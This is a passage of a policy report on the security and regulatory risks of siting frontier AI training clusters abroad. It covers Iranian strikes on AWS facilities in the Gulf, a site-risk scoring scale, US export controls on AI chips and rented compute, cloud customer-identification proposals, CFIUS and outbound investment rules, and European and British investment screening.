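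AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another. A customer with copies in several zones can survive losing one to a fire or a power failure. This protection is weaker against a military campaign, which can hit several zones in the same week. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

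On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Work on the other two UAE zones continued. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain was more than AWS's redundancy could withstand, and that the company plans its next Bahrain update for early 2027. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

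Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility because of its role in supporting the American military. The US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. But Kahn notes that AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim and that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected military computing.

In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened a list of American technology companies and claimed to have struck Oracle in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's facility in Bahrain. Neither claim was independently verified, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. A strike on Amazon has partial support. According to Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility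 after an Iranian attack, and a source told the Financial Times that Amazon's operations had been damaged.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of this. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so its outage doesn't confirm the claim. Some later coverage, including Tom's Hardware's, still treats the claim as fact.

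Iran has also threatened AI sites. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first one-gigawatt phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target and included a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the site's correct location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

The damaged AWS sites were ordinary cloud facilities, so they are indirect evidence about training clusters. In a strike on a training cluster, a developer would lose chips, buildings and time, but little of the model if it regularly saved copies in another country. Those losses could be large at Stargate UAE, where the first gigawatt costs $30 billion.

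### What hardening can do

Concrete walls and buried halls protect servers better than an ordinary warehouse does, but they do less to protect the equipment around them. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and even an underground one has to release that heat outside. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Generators, gas turbines and power lines are exposed too. Brookings considers air defenses and anti-drone jamming useful but costly, and doubts they can reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones.

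Four people told Reuters that the UAE is considering air defenses and underground buildings for its AI campus. Three said the redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete. The Straits Times reports that the first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection, while the rest of the campus is likely to be spread across several sites. The most sensitive data might go inside mountains. G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

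Using several sites reduces the loss from an attack on any one of them, but it can make theft easier. More buildings mean more guards, more local staff and more network links to protect, and if the sites share a training run, each holds a copy of the weights. Spreading a run across sites also conflicts with the draft SL5 standard, which confines each enclave to one building and restricts traffic between enclaves.

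Even a small chance of attack can outweigh a site's commercial advantage. In the Carnegie model, a site in the Emirates is worth only 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. If the site were uninsured, a chance of about 3.4 percent that it would be a total loss on opening would cancel that advantage. If the loss came later, the break-even probability would be higher, because the site would already have earned part of its value.

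This danger depends more on which countries are nearby than on whether the site is abroad. Canada and Norway are foreign too, but Iranian drones do not threaten data centers there. Domestic sites also face some risk, since Winter-Levy expects attacks on data centers to spread beyond the Middle East and saboteurs can work anywhere. But the Gulf sites were exposed to a nearby state with many cheap drones, and no agreement with the host country could have changed that.

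### Losing the power to regulate

A home state needs permission to inspect a site abroad, so it has a harder time checking what a cluster there is doing or stopping a dangerous training run. The host state gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips, according to Transformer.

Remote customers make this harder because they can use a cluster without going near it. Egan pointed out in May 2025 that even American law did not require cloud companies to check in depth who their customers were, and argued that such checks are harder to ensure when another country is responsible for them. She cited the shell company through which Huawei obtained chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. When a site moves abroad, though, a home state that doesn't already require these checks loses only the option of introducing a requirement it can easily enforce.

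The best reply comes from Richardson and colleagues, who argue that a home state can regulate through the companies that operate data centers. Operators can keep records, verify what AI companies say about their use of computing power, and cut off customers who break the rules. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that the team could link to an American or Chinese operator, and in eight others, Chinese companies did. The home state loses much more when a foreign company runs the site than when one of its own does.

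Many host governments want to limit this kind of foreign control. India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI plan promote domestic data centers to protect national interests or sovereignty.

### Rating two sites

Brookings expects the severity of these risks to depend on who operates a site, what work it does and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. It has not yet published a method for comparing sites, but a simple scale can show how these conditions interact. For each risk, a site gets one exposure point for each condition in the table that applies.

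| Risk | Conditions, one point each |
|---|---|
| Theft | Site is abroad; a rival of the home state has close ties with the host; the owner or operator is not a home-state company |
| Compulsion | Site is abroad; no independent court reviews government orders; the operator is a host-state company |
| Leverage | Site is abroad; the host's foreign policy often differs from the home state's; the owner or operator is a host-state company |
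| Physical attack | A hostile state's drones or short-range missiles can reach the site; that state has threatened data centers there; it has struck them |
| Lost regulation | Site is abroad; the operator is not a home-state company; the tenant is not a home-state company |

The exposure is then multiplied by a stake of 1 if the loss takes weeks to repair, 2 if it takes about a year or more, and 3 if another state could get a frontier model. An ordinary American site with an American owner, operator and tenant scores zero, because the scale measures only added risk.

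Two hypothetical sites both have American tenants. The first is a one-gigawatt campus for training frontier models, in a partner state that is in a conflict zone and has close ties with China. A local state-backed company owns the campus, and an American cloud company operates it. The second is a data center in a closely allied country, out of range of hostile drones. An American company owns and operates the building and uses it to serve a frontier model to customers.

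| Risk | Training campus, partner state | Inference site, close ally |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Compulsion | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Leverage | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Physical attack | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Lost regulation | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

Both sites get the highest stake for theft and compulsion because both hold frontier weights. The other stakes are lower at the inference site because its customers can switch to another data center. Physical attack accounts for 6 of the campus's 29 points, so the campus would still score 23 if a lasting peace removed that risk.

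The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Campus (29) | Ally site (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Host: swap close ally and partner state | 15 | 18 |
| Workload: swap training and inference, still with frontier weights | 22 | 10 |
| Workload: serve only models whose weights are already public | 12 | 4 |
| Owner: swap local and American company | 24 | 12 |
| Operator: host-state company | 34 | 16 |

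Removing frontier weights changes the campus's score the most, followed by moving it to a close ally. For the inference site, the host matters most, followed by the operator. The difference between training and inference matters less than it might seem, since a training campus in the ally with an American owner and operator scores 10, while an inference site with the same model in the partner state scores 18.

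These numbers are judgments, and they leave out how well each building is protected. An American site at SL3 could be easier to steal from than a foreign one at SL4. The scale also counts the loss of customers' data as minor. If a government thought that data mattered as much as frontier weights, the campus would score 22 instead of 12 after the weights were removed, and moving it to a close ally would reduce the risk twice as much as changing its workload.

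## What export controls and cloud rules reach

A frontier cluster outside China nearly always needs American chips, so the US government's most direct power over a foreign site is to block their export or set conditions on it. BIS does this under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. Rented computing power is a service, so until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they would have needed a license to buy.

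### How a chip license works

Suppose an exporter wants to ship 10,000 H100s to the data center outside Oslo. The regulations cover the chips even though a factory in Taiwan made them, because of the foreign direct product rule. The exporter then has to answer four questions:

1. How does BIS classify the item?
2. Which country is it going to?
3. Where are the headquarters of the recipient and of its ultimate parent company?
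4. Who is the recipient, and what will it do with the item?

BIS puts AI chips for data centers under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Many servers also have encryption features and fall under other numbers. BIS adds the letter z to those numbers to show that the servers contain controlled chips.

Paragraph a of 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, those with a TPP of at least 4,800. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security also included smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and an H100's is about 19. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 6, so paragraph a covers it even though its TPP is half the main threshold. Without the density test, a designer could split one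 powerful chip into several small ones and sell them as a set.

BIS sorts countries into groups, and exporters need a license to send these chips to countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4. Norway is in none of the three, so the Oslo shipment doesn't need a license because of its destination. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored this system in place of the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and added five countries.

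The answer to the last question, about who will use the goods and for what, can stop a shipment to any country. Exporters need a license to send some or all controlled goods to organizations on BIS's Entity List, and BIS also restricts exports for military and weapons uses. The shipment would need a license if the Oslo operator were on the list, or if the exporter knew that the chips would go to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

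When an export requires a license, the exporter can check whether a license exception covers it. The November 2026 rule kept one such exception, for certain chip manufacturing work. If no exception covers the export, the exporter applies for a license from BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

### Overseas units of Chinese companies

Since November 17, 2023, a buyer's headquarters has been a separate test for whether an exporter needs a license to sell it advanced chips. The exporter needs one if the buyer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or is a subsidiary of a company that is, wherever the subsidiary is located. The exporter would therefore need a license to sell the Oslo chips to a Chinese cloud company's Norwegian subsidiary, but this test would not require one for a Norwegian buyer with a Norwegian parent.

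This test became uncertain in 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the moved requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that BIS received questions about this.

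BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the 2023 license requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the requirement as remaining "in full force" for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever their units are. The guidance clarified an existing duty, so an exporter that had sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a license could not treat the earlier confusion as permission.

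The headquarters test follows corporate ownership, so it covers a subsidiary that buys chips but not a Chinese customer that rents them from a company with no Chinese parent.

### What a license can require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some export license applications with a presumption of approval, some with a presumption of denial, and others case by case. In January 2026, it moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, falls within the policy's limits on total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

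The new policy shows how strict license conditions can be. Under the Federal Register text, an exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. Its total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

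BIS can attach similar conditions to licenses for other countries. It could license chips for the Emirates on condition that an American company operates them, or that the site meets a given security level. BIS can impose such conditions only where the exporter needs a license, so it usually can't impose them on chips for Norway.

A company that expects many shipments can ask to become a validated end user. BIS vets the company in advance, and exporters can then send it approved items without a new license each time. BIS created this status in 2007 for civilian companies in China and extended it to data centers in October 2024. A data center applicant has to describe its customers, computing capacity, and physical and network security, and accept inspections. BIS can withdraw the status, as it did for the Chinese factories of the Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of 2025.

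The Diffusion Rule divided the data center version in two, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Companies headquartered in certain allied countries could apply for a "universal" authorization that covered sites in many countries, while a "national" authorization covered sites in one. This division was designed for a system in which exports to almost every country needed a license. Since the November 2026 rule removed that requirement, validated status has been useful only for exports to destinations and recipients that still require a license.

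Validated end user status is the most promising part of the licensing system for preventing the theft of model weights, because BIS examines the building and its operator as well as the country. But companies apply for it to avoid repeated license applications, which gives an operator in Norway or Japan no reason to apply, however poor its security.

### Why renting was outside the controls

In January 2009, long before controls on AI chips existed, BIS issued an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, concluding that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

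The reasoning depends on what the customer receives. A customer who rents a cluster sends in data and gets back results, while the machines stay with their operator. If the customer receives no controlled hardware, software or technology, the operator has exported nothing to that customer. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server, provided they could not download it and did not receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

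This distinction made sense for most business software, but it doesn't suit AI training. A company that trains a model on a rented cluster keeps the weights, which are what it wanted the chips for. By 2025 a Chinese company needed a license to send 10,000 H100s to its subsidiary in Malaysia but could rent as many from a Malaysian operator without one.

Even then, renting had some limits. In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial developers in China, even though the Chinese military might later use their models.

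### The control on rented computing

The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it for inspection on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because of a recent executive order.

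BIS did not declare that renting is an export. Its new section 744.24 is an end-use control, so it requires a license for the hardware because of what someone will do with it. The requirement applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The items are advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or related software and technology.
2. Someone is exporting the items from the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country.
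3. That party has "knowledge" that the items are for a data center that will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to a subsidiary of one.
4. The computing power provided exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

This rule depends on who uses the data center, which can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. It applies equally to Norwegian and Malaysian operators that rent large clusters to Chinese developers.

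"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip maker that sells to an operator whose main tenant is publicly known to be Chinese cannot avoid the control by leaving the tenant out of the contract. BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to examine their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. An exporter that asks careful questions and is convincingly lied to may still lack knowledge, so a well-hidden tenant can evade the control for a while.

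The words "directly or indirectly" cover access provided through middlemen. If a Singaporean reseller rents capacity from the operator and passes it to a company in Shanghai, the operator must count that company as a customer too.

Normally, a foreign-made server can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also removes this exemption when a company knows that the server will go to a use prohibited under section 744.24.

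BIS will review these license applications case by case, so some could be approved. The newest chips, such as Blackwell, are too powerful for the January 2026 policy on sales to China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of getting permission to rent them abroad than to import them. BIS's first decisions will show whether this is also true in practice.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS considers them less dangerous. But an operator can switch the same chips to a language model, so someone has to check how a tenant uses the chips after they arrive under the exemption.

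### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000, and a cluster of 100,000 exceeds it about 130 times. Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Nvidia sells its GB200 system in racks of 72 chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000 by the company's published speeds. Four full racks are just below the threshold, and five exceed it.

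No company could train a current frontier model on 760 H100s in a reasonable time, but it could still do serious work with them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. A tenant just under the threshold could match that in about five months. V3 is two years old, and models of its generation are now far behind the frontier.

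The threshold measures capacity at a given moment, not total computing over time, so a tenant can rent 750 H100s for as long as it likes. It also doesn't distinguish between training and inference. This simplifies the exporter's task, because it is easier to estimate how many chips a customer will use than what the customer will run on them.

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's capacity between buildings. BIS therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 300 H100s in each of three data centers near Kuala Lumpur. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the control applies.

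The definition will be harder to apply when the sites belong to different operators. With methods such as DiLoCo, a tenant can split a training run across sites over ordinary internet connections, and no operator would need to know about the other sites. It is uncertain whether BIS would regard such sites as linked. Morrison Foerster expects public comments to focus on the threshold and how capacity is added up to reach it, and advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from their other capacity.

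### Later changes and existing services

Export controls usually apply when goods move, but an operator can find a new tenant years after its chips arrive. BIS addresses this in the EAR, under which a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country can count as a transfer even if nobody moves the item. So if an operator in Thailand bought H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, it has to get a license first, even if it took no part in the original export.

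Operators that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat may be more effective than a fine, since an operator that wants to stay competitive will need new chips within a few years. It is weaker against an operator that already has enough chips or plans to switch to Chinese ones.

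Operators can also dispute the legal basis. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably argue that it followed the bureau's published position.

The rule took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterwards. The deadline for existing services is four weeks after comments close, so operators may have to apply for a license before they know whether the threshold will change.

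### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert chips to someone else. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

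Chip exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a license, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. For example, an American tenant at DayOne's large site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, could buy its own chips and install them there without a license. If DayOne, which is headquartered in Singapore, bought the same chips for the same building, the exporter would need a license.

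The table shows how the rules apply to several cases, assuming the chips fall under 3A090, no license exception or validated status applies, and nobody involved is on the Entity List or working for a military.

| Case | Does anyone need a license? |
|---|---|
| US company buys chips for Norway | No |
| Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys chips for Norway | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
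| Chinese company rents 500 H100s from a Norwegian operator | No, because the capacity is under the threshold |
| Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s from a Norwegian operator | Yes, if the exporter or operator knows |
| Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| US company buys chips for Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report |
| US company buys chips for the Emirates | Yes, because of the destination |

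The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to license requirements to have advanced chips made by a foundry elsewhere. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the number of ways to do so. Without these restrictions, a Chinese company could use a foreign design firm as a front to have its own chips made, and would not need to buy or rent American ones.

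BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may consider penalties such as import restrictions and new license requirements. Although the rule places no direct duty on host governments, these threats give them a reason to supervise data centers on their territory.

### Customers of American clouds

The November 2026 rule applies to chips in foreign data centers. When an American cloud company buys chips for a site in Texas and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, the chips stay in the United States, so there is no export to license. Two other measures would cover that customer, but neither is in force.

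The older cloud proposal began with an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. The order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI added a duty to report large training runs, and Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024.

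The proposal would require American providers of computing infrastructure to run a customer identification program. They would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses it used, and find out who ultimately owned the account. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would need similar programs. The Commerce Department could also restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign customers or countries if it found that they used American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

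Under the reporting duty, a provider would have to tell Commerce within 15 days about a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the threshold in 29 days. At the same efficiency, 760 H100s would need more than ten years. The November 2026 rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the reporting duty would have.

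The customer identification rule is still a proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main instruction to require reports on training runs, but Trump's 2021 order still supports the identity checks. If Commerce completed the rule, it would learn which foreign companies rent large clusters from American providers, including those that use resellers to hide their identity. BIS could use that information to enforce section 744.24, whose knowledge standard depends on someone finding out who the customer is.

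The Remote Access Security Act would amend export law to let BIS control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network when that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate the rental of chips directly, including chips that stay in the United States, without having to find an export or transfer of hardware. BIS would have to write rules under the act before anything was banned.

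The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. In January 2026 the House passed the current bill 369 to 22. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS wrote its November rule as a control on hardware, as one would expect from an agency that did not yet have the new power.

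The rule has made the bill less urgent for data centers abroad but not for those in the United States, which hold about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. The remaining gap is therefore potentially large. But the US government can already inspect an American data center and order its operator to produce records, so a dangerous tenant there is easier to find and cut off.

### Where an American developer may train

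None of these rules directly limits where an American company trains its own models. They govern where chips go, who owns the companies that receive them, and who uses the computing power. An American developer can rent an existing cluster of any size in Norway and train a frontier model on it without asking BIS for permission. The proposed cloud measures would not change this, because they concern foreign customers.

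The rules affect the developer indirectly when it needs new chips in a country to which chip exports require a license. BIS can refuse chips for a campus in the Emirates, limit their number or set conditions for their use, and any of these could prevent a training run there. The exclusion for American companies prevents BIS from doing this in the five countries added in November. A developer could put a very large cluster in Malaysia, and the exporter's main additional duty would be to report the shipments.

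Model weights have even fewer restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, would have put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the control list as entry 4E091. The November 2026 rule deleted that entry. The government now requires a license to send a single H100 to Abu Dhabi but has no specific license requirement for sending a frontier model's weights there. General restrictions on weapons uses and on dealings with embargoed countries still apply.

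BIS could probably do more without a new statute. It has already written a worldwide license requirement for chips and a control on weights, and it could write them again. In Section 744.24, BIS made the supply of chips depend on who will rent them. It could similarly make supply depend on whether a site that trains frontier models meets a security standard. Such a rule would reach American developers abroad through their hardware, but not a site built entirely with chips outside US jurisdiction.

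Export law usually keeps license applications and their terms confidential. BIS may already have barred an American company from training a frontier model at a particular foreign site, and the public would have no reliable way to find out.

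## What investment screening reaches

Governments can also influence where AI is trained by screening cross-border investment. Screening usually applies to foreign investment coming into a country, but since January 2025 the United States has also restricted some American investment in other countries. Both are meant to keep sensitive companies and know-how away from rivals, so they apply to a data center abroad only in special cases.

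### Which deals CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), it can review three main kinds of deal:

1. A foreign person gains control of a US business.
2. A foreign person makes a noncontrolling investment in a US business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.
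3. A foreign person buys or leases certain real estate.

The CFIUS regulations set no fixed percentage of shares for control. They define control as the power to decide important matters for a company, including whether to close or relocate its facilities. An investor with 15 percent of the shares and the right to decide where a company puts its data centers could therefore have control. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over selling the whole company, don't count as control.

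Whether CFIUS can review a noncontrolling investment depends more on the rights the investor gets than on the size of the stake. CFIUS can review even a small stake if it comes with a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive part of the business.

Many training sites would not qualify as sensitive businesses. The only data centers named in the regulations' list of critical infrastructure are those located with the landing stations of undersea cables. A critical technology business has to design, make, test or develop the technology, so a company that only uses advanced chips does not count. *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a data center company can also qualify by holding Americans' sensitive personal data. A site used only for training, however, may hold little of that data.

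An AI developer is more likely to qualify than the owner of the data center it rents. CFIUS takes most of its definition of critical technologies from the export control list. When BIS took the weights of closed frontier models off that list in November 2026, it therefore removed the simplest argument that every frontier developer is a critical technology business. Some still qualify because they design advanced chips or hold sensitive data on more than a million people.

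The Abu Dhabi company G42 went through a review of this kind when it agreed in 2024 to invest $335 million in Cerebras, an American company that makes AI chips and runs data centers. The companies notified CFIUS and later changed the deal to nonvoting shares. The review held up Cerebras's plan to list on the stock market until March 2025, when the company announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

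### Filing and conditions

Most CFIUS filing is voluntary, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes. Filing is mandatory for some investments in critical technology, and when a buyer at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government takes at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business. CFIUS can review a deal that nobody filed, even after it closes. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) expected data centers and large power systems to draw disproportionate attention this year.

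A full CFIUS review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45, or 60 in special cases. CFIUS handled 347 transactions in 2025, including 207 full notices (Paul, Weiss, *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, 2026). It investigated 55 percent of the notices, and presidents issued two orders against deals that year (Pillsbury, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*).

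CFIUS can suspend a deal or clear it on conditions, but only the president can block it. At a data center, the conditions might keep the investor's staff out of the server halls, require American security officers or let the government approve equipment suppliers. Conditions can also cover location, as in 2025, when President Trump let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel under an agreement that requires the government's consent before the company moves production or jobs out of the country. CFIUS could ask an AI developer with a new foreign investor to promise not to move its training runs abroad without the government's consent, if it could show that the investment itself created the risk.

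### New buildings and military neighbors

A foreign company that builds a data center from scratch doesn't acquire an existing US business, so CFIUS lacks its usual basis for review. It can still review the project if the land is at certain ports or close to a listed military or government site, which means within one mile of most listed sites and up to 100 miles from some.

The best-documented case involving a computing site is a bitcoin mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought the land in 2022 and installed mining machines there. The site was less than a mile from an Air Force base that controls nuclear missiles. MineOne had not filed with CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment and sell the land, partly because the specialized foreign-made machines could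 have helped with spying. The same reasoning could apply to a Chinese-owned AI cluster there.

Whether CFIUS has jurisdiction can depend on whether a base is on the list. In 2022, the Chinese company Fufeng bought land for a corn mill about 12 miles from another Air Force base, in North Dakota. CFIUS concluded that it had no jurisdiction because that base was not on the list. The Treasury added the base the next year.

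President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 directs officials to consider wider powers over greenfield investments and real estate near sensitive facilities, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Under the policy, the administration will seek the greenfield powers in consultation with Congress. Those powers would apply to foreigners who build in the United States, so they would not cover Americans who build in the Gulf.

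### American money going out

The US Treasury Department's outbound investment rules prohibit Americans from making some investments in Chinese technology companies, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, and require them to report some other investments. The rules cover advanced chips, quantum technology and AI.

For AI, the rules depend partly on the computing power used for training. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and they have to report investments in one that develops a model trained with more than 10²³. Stricter rules apply to military and surveillance systems. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so the ban covers any Chinese company that trains frontier models.

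The rules count joint ventures, loans that give the lender shareholder-like rights, and developing new facilities in China for the covered activities as investments. An American company that built a data center in Shanghai with a Chinese AI developer could therefore break them. The rules can also apply outside China, depending on the partner's nationality. A joint venture in Abu Dhabi with a Chinese developer could be covered, but one with an Emirati company normally would not be.

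Congress put the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act did not immediately change the rules but requires new Treasury regulations by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) reports that these regulations will extend the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela. They will also add high-performance computing and hypersonic systems.

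The list does not include Malaysia, India, Norway or any Gulf state. Unless a party from a listed country is involved, an American developer can build a training campus in any of these countries, and an American bank can lend it the money, without notifying the Treasury.

Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) notes that the act authorizes $150 million a year for the program for two years, more than three times the 2025 CFIUS budget of about $45 million.

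### How Europe and Britain screen investors

A host state usually receives these investments, so its inbound screening can apply where American law does not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to have a screening system from January 17, 2028. Foreign investors in certain kinds of company will need the state's approval before their deals close. The state will have 45 days for an initial review and can then investigate further.

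The regulation's list of sectors includes developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which EU law presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The list does not specifically name data centers. A company in "digital infrastructure" needs approval for a foreign investment only if the member state has judged the company critical, and the regulation gives cloud providers as an example of companies to assess. The data center that houses a frontier model could therefore escape mandatory review even though the model's developer could not.

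The regulation also exempts greenfield investments, which build new facilities, from mandatory approval, though member states may choose to screen them. If a Gulf fund bought a critical cloud company in France, France would have to notify the other member states and the European Commission, because a foreign government controls the buyer. They could object, but France would decide whether to allow the purchase. If the fund built a new data center instead, EU law would not require it to get France's approval.

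Britain's National Security and Investment Act has applied since January 2022. Its 17 sensitive areas include AI and data infrastructure, and anyone buying into a company in those areas must get approval before their stake passes 25, 50 or 75 percent. British buyers need approval too, as the law firm Ashurst's *UK National Security and Investment Control Regime* points out.

The UK's current definition of data infrastructure covers only some data centers, such as those that connect telecom networks. In March 2026 the government decided to add all data centers that companies run for outside customers. It rejected a size threshold because a small site can be vital and one buyer could acquire many small sites, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The definition in the government's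 2025 consultation of the same title would cover a data hall rented to an AI developer but probably not one that a developer builds only for itself. The change still needed secondary legislation in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI.

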